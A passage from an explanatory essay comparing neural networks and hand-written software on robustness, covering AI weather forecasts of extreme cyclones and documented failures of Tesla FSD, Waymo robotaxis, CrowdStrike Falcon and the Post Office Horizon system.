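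The error was not apparent from the output. Sun and colleagues ran each forecast many times from slightly different starting conditions. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, every run of the networks trained without strong storms wrongly predicted that it would weaken at first, so comparing the runs would not have exposed the mistake. A few runs for other storms did reach 970 hectopascals, but only because the calculation had become unstable and was about to break down. Standard scores did not reveal the error either, because all three groups did about equally well on global weather, on weaker storms and on the paths of the strong ones.

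Two further versions of the network were trained without the strong storms of just one ocean, either the Western Pacific or the North Atlantic. They predicted that ocean's Category 5 storms much better than the version trained without strong storms from any ocean, so they had transferred something they learned from storms elsewhere. Equally deep low-pressure systems outside the tropics, which all versions had seen, did not help. Those storms draw their energy from a different process, and their winds are related to pressure in a different way. The training data had to contain the same kind of event, but it could come from another region. This may also be why GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024 well. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the event resembled past extremes in other regions. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* calls this effect translocation.

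Sun and colleagues measured how much the networks depend on examples, but they did not run a physics-based model alongside them, so their experiment does not show how much worse the networks do than hand-written code. Deleting storms from an archive would not change the equations in a physics-based program, but its programmers knew that major hurricanes exist and had decades to check how their code handled them.

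Physics can also supply the missing examples, and Sun and colleagues consider it promising to simulate very strong storms and add them to the training data. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, produce such storms with the method used to find adversarial examples. They use a weather model's gradient to find a small change in the starting conditions that turns an ordinary storm into an extreme one. In their main example, Hurricane Fiona, which went north over the Atlantic in 2022, turns west like Hurricane Sandy in 2012, and its central pressure falls even lower. Such sensitivity is a defect in an image classifier, but a weather model needs some of it because the atmosphere itself is sensitive to small changes.

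### Where networks lead on cyclones

When their training data include strong storms, networks are now very good at predicting where a cyclone will go. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compared two networks with ECMWF's ensemble on storms from 2025. The better network, FGN, gave more accurate probabilities than the ensemble for the storm's position in about 90 per cent of the 41 storms they could score. It also located the areas of strongest wind and lowest pressure more accurately.

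However, both networks underestimated peak winds at short and medium lead times, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10 per cent of the reference. This looks like the ceiling that Zhang and colleagues found, but the networks may instead have learned the error from ERA5, which understates cyclone winds. Their wind speeds remained close to ERA5's even after further training on better data.

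If the training data cause the problem, better data should fix it. In *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) trained a network of the same type as FGN on global weather and a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones. Five days ahead, its forecasts of a storm's position were off by 230 km on average, compared with 370 km for ECMWF's ensemble. Three days ahead, its wind speed forecasts were 3.75 knots more accurate than those of HAFS, a physics-based hurricane model that American forecasters use. Sudden strengthening remained hard for every system to predict. The network scored 0.5 and the other models just below 0.3 on a measure that divides correct warnings by the sum of correct warnings, false alarms and misses.

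Google DeepMind developed this network and led the evaluation, though staff of the US National Hurricane Center took part. The test also differs from Sun and colleagues' in that the network had trained on severe storms up to the end of the year before each test. The result is evidence that the weakness can be repaired for known kinds of event, but it does not show how the network would perform on a storm stronger than any in the database.

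Physics-based programs remained useful even where the network was better. Forecasters average several models, and for wind speeds at long lead times the existing average beat the network alone. Adding the network improved that average by about 6 per cent overall. The physics-based programs' errors often resembled one another more than they resembled the network's. Because the two kinds of model are less likely to make the same mistake, a disagreement between them can warn a forecaster of an error that several similar networks might all make.

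### A randomised trial of video streaming

Researchers can replay the weather of 2020 for any forecasting system, because the forecast does not change the weather. They can't replay recorded conditions in this way for a control program, because its actions change the conditions that follow. For example, the picture quality a video player selects for the next few seconds affects how much video it has in reserve, and therefore its next selection.

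*Learning in situ* (Yan and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to avoid this problem. The team's public website, Puffer, streams six live television channels and randomly assigns each viewing session to one of several control programs, without viewers knowing which. The programs included a simple hand-written rule and learned programs trained in simulation. Random assignment gives each program the same mixture of slow connections, unusual networks and other difficulties, including ones that no experimenter thought of.

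A program trained in simulation undergoes a distribution shift as soon as it controls a real connection, but a short hand-written rule may not. For example, the rule "lower the quality when less than five seconds of video are in reserve" depends on a quantity that means the same thing in a simulator and on a real connection. The rule may underuse a fast connection, but it relies on few assumptions that could be false. A test in the simulator would favor the learned program because it was trained there, so only a trial on real connections can establish whether it keeps its advantage.

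### The tasks that are missing

Comparisons like these are possible only where both kinds of system work reasonably well, which excludes most of the tasks that made neural networks famous. No hand-written program sorts photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes well enough to compare with a network on foggy or snowy images. Weather forecasting is an exception because physicists know the equations that govern the atmosphere. ECMWF's programmers have also refined their code over decades, so a comparison based on weather shows hand-written code at its best.

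Including the missing tasks would not be a simple fix, because the accuracy of a program that hardly works cannot fall far. Suppose a hand-written classifier gets 12 per cent of clear photographs right and 10 per cent of foggy ones, while a network gets 95 and 70 per cent. The program loses two percentage points and the network loses 25, so by the size of the loss the program degrades more gracefully, even though the network is far more accurate on both kinds of photograph.

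Selection also affects the tasks that are included in a comparison. The 1991 study included soybean diseases and chess endgames, but people had already turned the leaves and chess positions into lists of well-chosen features. Shavlik and colleagues suspected that this preparation explained why even the perceptron did well. Human experts had done the part of the task that is hardest to program, such as finding the spots on a leaf, before ID3 or the learned system it was compared with started.

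The comparisons also leave out tasks at the other extreme, such as sorting, where a short program is correct on lists of any length. Few people would replace that program with a network that is right most of the time. If researchers included many such tasks, networks would look far more brittle than they do in weather forecasting.

An engineer choosing between two working forecasting systems can ignore the tasks missing from these comparisons, but those tasks matter to the 1980s dispute over how to build an intelligent machine in general. Lenat and Feigenbaum complained that an expert system becomes useless just outside its narrow field. Photographs are outside the field of nearly every hand-written program, so a comparison that omits them also omits the largest failure of hand-written systems.

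## Failures recorded in use

Operators, users and fallback procedures can determine how far a failure in a deployed system spreads and how soon anyone notices it, but laboratory comparisons mostly leave them out. The best records come from official investigations and the operators' own accounts of serious failures.

### Cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system that drives the car while a human driver must stay ready to intervene. It relies only on cameras to monitor the road. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it added a degradation detection system, software meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver.

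The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system in October 2024, citing four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. In one of them, a Tesla killed a pedestrian. By March 2026 the regulator had identified nine crashes. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), in the crashes it reviewed the system either did not detect poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before impact. A car at 100 km/h travels 28 metres in one second, which is barely enough time for even an attentive driver to reach the brake. NHTSA found further crashes of this kind in Tesla's responses, and in each of them FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

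The driving software and its warning system therefore failed together, which is not surprising if both depend on the same cameras. Tesla began developing an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, one day after reporting a fatal crash that had happened seven months earlier. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed in the cars. NHTSA has doubts about the updated version as well.

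In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent in July, NHTSA asked Tesla how many of the detector's training examples show fog, glare or dust, where the company set the threshold for an alert, and how many false alarms and misses resulted. These questions make sense only if the detector is itself a trained classifier, which may miss kinds of poor visibility that its training data lack. NHTSA also asked about changes that Tesla made to reduce false alarms and unnecessary braking. The simplest such change is to raise the threshold, but this also makes the detector miss more real hazards.

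A driver can miss a warning even when the system correctly detects a problem. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA has asked Tesla why. It has also asked the company to justify public statements such as Elon Musk's claim that FSD "can operate in all conditions", because a driver who believes this has less reason to watch the road in fog.

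The investigation now covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, and six more incidents are under review. Tesla's answers were due in August 2026. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the investigation as still under way.

### A power cut in San Francisco

Waymo's robotaxis have no driver to warn, so they need another fallback. On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote operator to confirm that this is the safest choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They also sent so many requests that a backlog built up, and cars stood in the road while they waited for an answer.

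A gradual increase in requests from robotaxis can have a sudden effect once it exceeds what the operators can handle. Suppose 20 operators each handle one request a minute. They can keep up with 18 requests a minute, but at 25 the backlog grows by five cars every minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait 15 minutes. Each stationary car also holds up traffic, including other robotaxis. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, operators may need to free particular cars before others can move, which is difficult if the system treats every car as independent.

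Waymo's account of the timing is consistent with this. A company director told a city hearing in March 2026 that the cars had managed the early stages of the blackout without many problems, according to The Voice of San Francisco. However, the same outlet quotes the head of the city's emergency department as saying that problems with the cars began "almost immediately".

SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counts more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis in its summary of the hearing, though some cars may be counted more than once. People had to retrieve at least 63 of the cars by hand. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire. An emergency dispatcher who phoned Waymo's hotline spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Waymo announced a little after 7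 p.m. that it had suspended the service, Mission Local (2025) reported.

The scale of the disruption came from the fallback, whatever the cars' networks got right or wrong at individual junctions. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. Stopping to ask a person is a sensible rule as long as someone is free to answer, but its designers had not built in that condition. MYCIN's advice on antibiotics also depended on a condition that its designers had not built in. In March Waymo employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country.

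### New reasons to stop

After the blackout, Waymo gave its cars information about regional power cuts so that they would cross junctions with unlit traffic lights more decisively. It also changed its staffing for large incidents. These measures addressed the known trigger, but the cars have since stalled for other reasons.

On 4 July 2026, more than 30 autonomous vehicles got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks show, and others stopped in traffic lanes among the crowds. In KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026), the president of the firefighters' union said that when the first car in a line doesn't know what to do, the rest stop behind it and block the road.

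Waymo's robotaxis have failed in floods both by driving into the water and by stopping and blocking junctions. In May, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles and issued a software update after some had driven into flooded roads in Texas. A car later drove into a flooded street in Atlanta, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). In November, during heavy rain in San Francisco, cars stopped in or near the water and blocked junctions. Waymo had tightened its limits on driving in bad weather after the recall, which may have kept more cars out of deep water but contributed to the stalls, though no published analysis establishes this.

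Before the next storms, on 23 November, Waymo suspended its Bay Area service. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) adds that the cars had also stopped using freeways in every state, after California's regulator barred them from freeways there following incidents with emergency vehicles and construction sites. A pause like this resembles a language model's refusal to answer, except that people make the decision, using a weather forecast that the car does not need to process.

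### One missing value

One of the most disruptive recent failures of hand-written software appeared within minutes. CrowdStrike's security program, Falcon, runs deep inside Windows and frequently receives files of new patterns to look for. On 19 July 2024, the company sent out a faulty file. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows computers crashed, which stopped flights, hospital appointments and payments around the world.

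CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, published that August, traced the crash to a mismatch between two numbers. The new type of pattern had 21 fields, but the code that called the pattern matcher supplied only 20 values. In simplified form, the matcher worked like this:

```
for i = 1 to 21:
    if pattern[i] is not "anything":
        compare(pattern[i], value[i])
```

Earlier files had "anything" in the twenty-first field, so the program never tried to read the missing value. The file of 19 July contained a real condition there, so the program tried to read a twenty-first value, reached memory that it should not have read, and crashed the whole operating system. This is the same kind of mistake as the unchecked loop in the fuzz tests of 1989. CrowdStrike's tests had missed it because they also used "anything" in that field, and because a separate program that checked new files wrongly treated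 all 21 values as available.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet received it. Many of the others crashed again each time they started, before they could download a correction, so staff had to start them in a special mode and delete the file in person. About ten days later, CrowdStrike reported that roughly 99 per cent of its Windows installations were running again.

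No other software could take over after this crash, because everything else on the computer depended on the component that failed. CrowdStrike had also sent the file to all its customers at once. It has since added the missing check and now releases such files in stages, so a similar mistake should crash a small group of computers first.

### Accounts that did not balance

Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the British Post Office, sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist. Branches began using it in 1999. Most branches are run by subpostmasters, self-employed managers whom the Post Office held responsible for missing money.

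In 2015, a subpostmaster at Dalmellington in Scotland moved £8,000 in cash from one branch to another, and Horizon recorded the transfer four times. The accounts then showed £32,000 instead of £8,000, an apparent loss of £24,000. Fujitsu found that the fault had been producing duplicates since 2010. It occurred only after a particular sequence of events at the counter, so nearly all transfers went through normally.

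Another fault could hide a discrepancy from a branch. If a clerk cancelled at a certain point while closing the accounts, the discrepancy could vanish from the branch's screen but remain in the Post Office's central records. According to notes of a 2010 meeting between Post Office and Fujitsu staff, the fault affected 62 branches, which would believe that their accounts balanced. Those at the meeting worried that news of the fault might reduce confidence in Horizon and affect court cases.

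Prosecutors, most often the Post Office itself, brought cases against more than 900 subpostmasters between 1999 and 2015. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not, and the subpostmasters had little access to the records that could have provided it. In December 2019 a High Court judge, Mr Justice Fraser, found that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that faults had caused shortfalls in branch accounts. Parliament overturned most of the remaining convictions in 2024. In the first volume of its report, published in 2025, the public inquiry concluded that Post Office employees knew or should have known that the system could make such errors.

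Subpostmasters complained about unexplained shortfalls from the first years. But a false shortfall looks exactly like theft or a counting mistake, and the organisation that could have investigated the software preferred those explanations.

### Noticing, diagnosing and repairing

| | Tesla in poor visibility | Waymo in the power cut | CrowdStrike | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | Seconds before a crash, or at impact | The same day | Minutes | Weeks for a branch, about 20 years for official acceptance |
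| Time to find the cause | Investigation still open after two years | Three days for Waymo's first account | 78 minutes to withdraw the file, 18 days for the full analysis | Often years for a single fault |
| Can people reproduce it? | No public reproduction | Only with many cars and dark signals at once | Yes, often at every start | Some faults, after the right sequence of steps |
| Did one repair remove it? | By Tesla's analysis, it might have affected 3 of 9 crashes | The known trigger, perhaps; cars stalled again for other reasons | Yes, but staff had to repair many computers individually | No, there were many separate faults |
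| How many copies failed together? | One car at a time | More than 1,500 stalls in one city | 8.5 million computers | Scattered branches, 62 in one case |

Whether a system is learned or hand-written does not determine how quickly people detect its failures. Everyone could see a blank screen or a car parked across a junction, but a wrong balance or a missed patch of fog gave no visible sign of failure. Horizon's code was readable in principle, but this did not help the subpostmasters for two decades because the people with access to it did not investigate properly or disclose what they knew.

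The expected difference between hand-written code and neural networks shows more clearly in how they are repaired. Once CrowdStrike's engineers had found the missing value, they could add it and be sure that the same software crash would not recur. Tesla can retrain its detector with more pictures of glare, but must then estimate how many future collisions that will prevent. The advantage of hand-written code applies to only one fault at a time. In Horizon, correcting the duplicated transfers did not fix the discrepancies that vanished from the screen.

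How many copies fail together depends mostly on whether they meet the same trigger at the same time. Every Tesla with the same software and hardware probably has much the same weakness in fog, but the cars run into fog at different times and places. CrowdStrike sent its trigger to millions of computers within 78 minutes. The blackout similarly exposed Waymo's cars to the same trigger at about the same time, and the cars also shared a queue. An operator can release an update of code or weights in stages, but has no such control over a power cut.

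### What the records leave out

Crash reports are a poor guide to how often a warning system fails. Suppose that 1,000 cars drive into blinding glare, the detector warns 990 drivers in time, and they all brake. Of the ten drivers without a warning, nine crash. An investigator who looks only at crashes will find nine, each with a missed warning. The investigator would find the same thing if the detector had warned nobody and 991 drivers had avoided the danger by themselves. NHTSA's nine cases show that the detector can fail in common conditions, but not how often it does.

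To estimate a rate, the regulator needs to know how much people use the system, and in July 2026 it was still asking Tesla for the miles driven each month with FSD on. Even the count of crashes is uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that its data and labelling did not allow it to identify all relevant crashes consistently, which the agency thinks may have led to under-reporting. *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (NHTSA, 2025) opened a separate audit of whether Tesla reports crashes on time. Outsiders have even less information. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified those crashes from federal records that are partly blacked out. Waymo declined to tell the San Francisco hearing how long its cars had obstructed traffic. By the company's own figure, its cars have 88 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries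 than human drivers in the city.

The records contain fewer silent errors than obvious ones because someone has to notice a failure before reporting it. If a hospital's neural network classifies chest scans by the scanner they came from and misses a case of pneumonia, the patient is diagnosed late and no one files an incident report. Poor calibration also goes unreported. Horizon is well documented only because hundreds of people fought for years to clear their names.

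It is also hard to tell whether a learned or a hand-designed part of a system failed. Falcon contains machine-learning models as well as the hand-written code that crashed. Tesla's detector appears to be learned, but people chose the threshold and the colour of the alert, and decided not to add a chime. A Waymo car that stops at a dark signal may have recognised the signal correctly and followed a fallback that people designed. Recording all of these incidents as "AI failure" would wrongly attribute designers' decisions to the networks.
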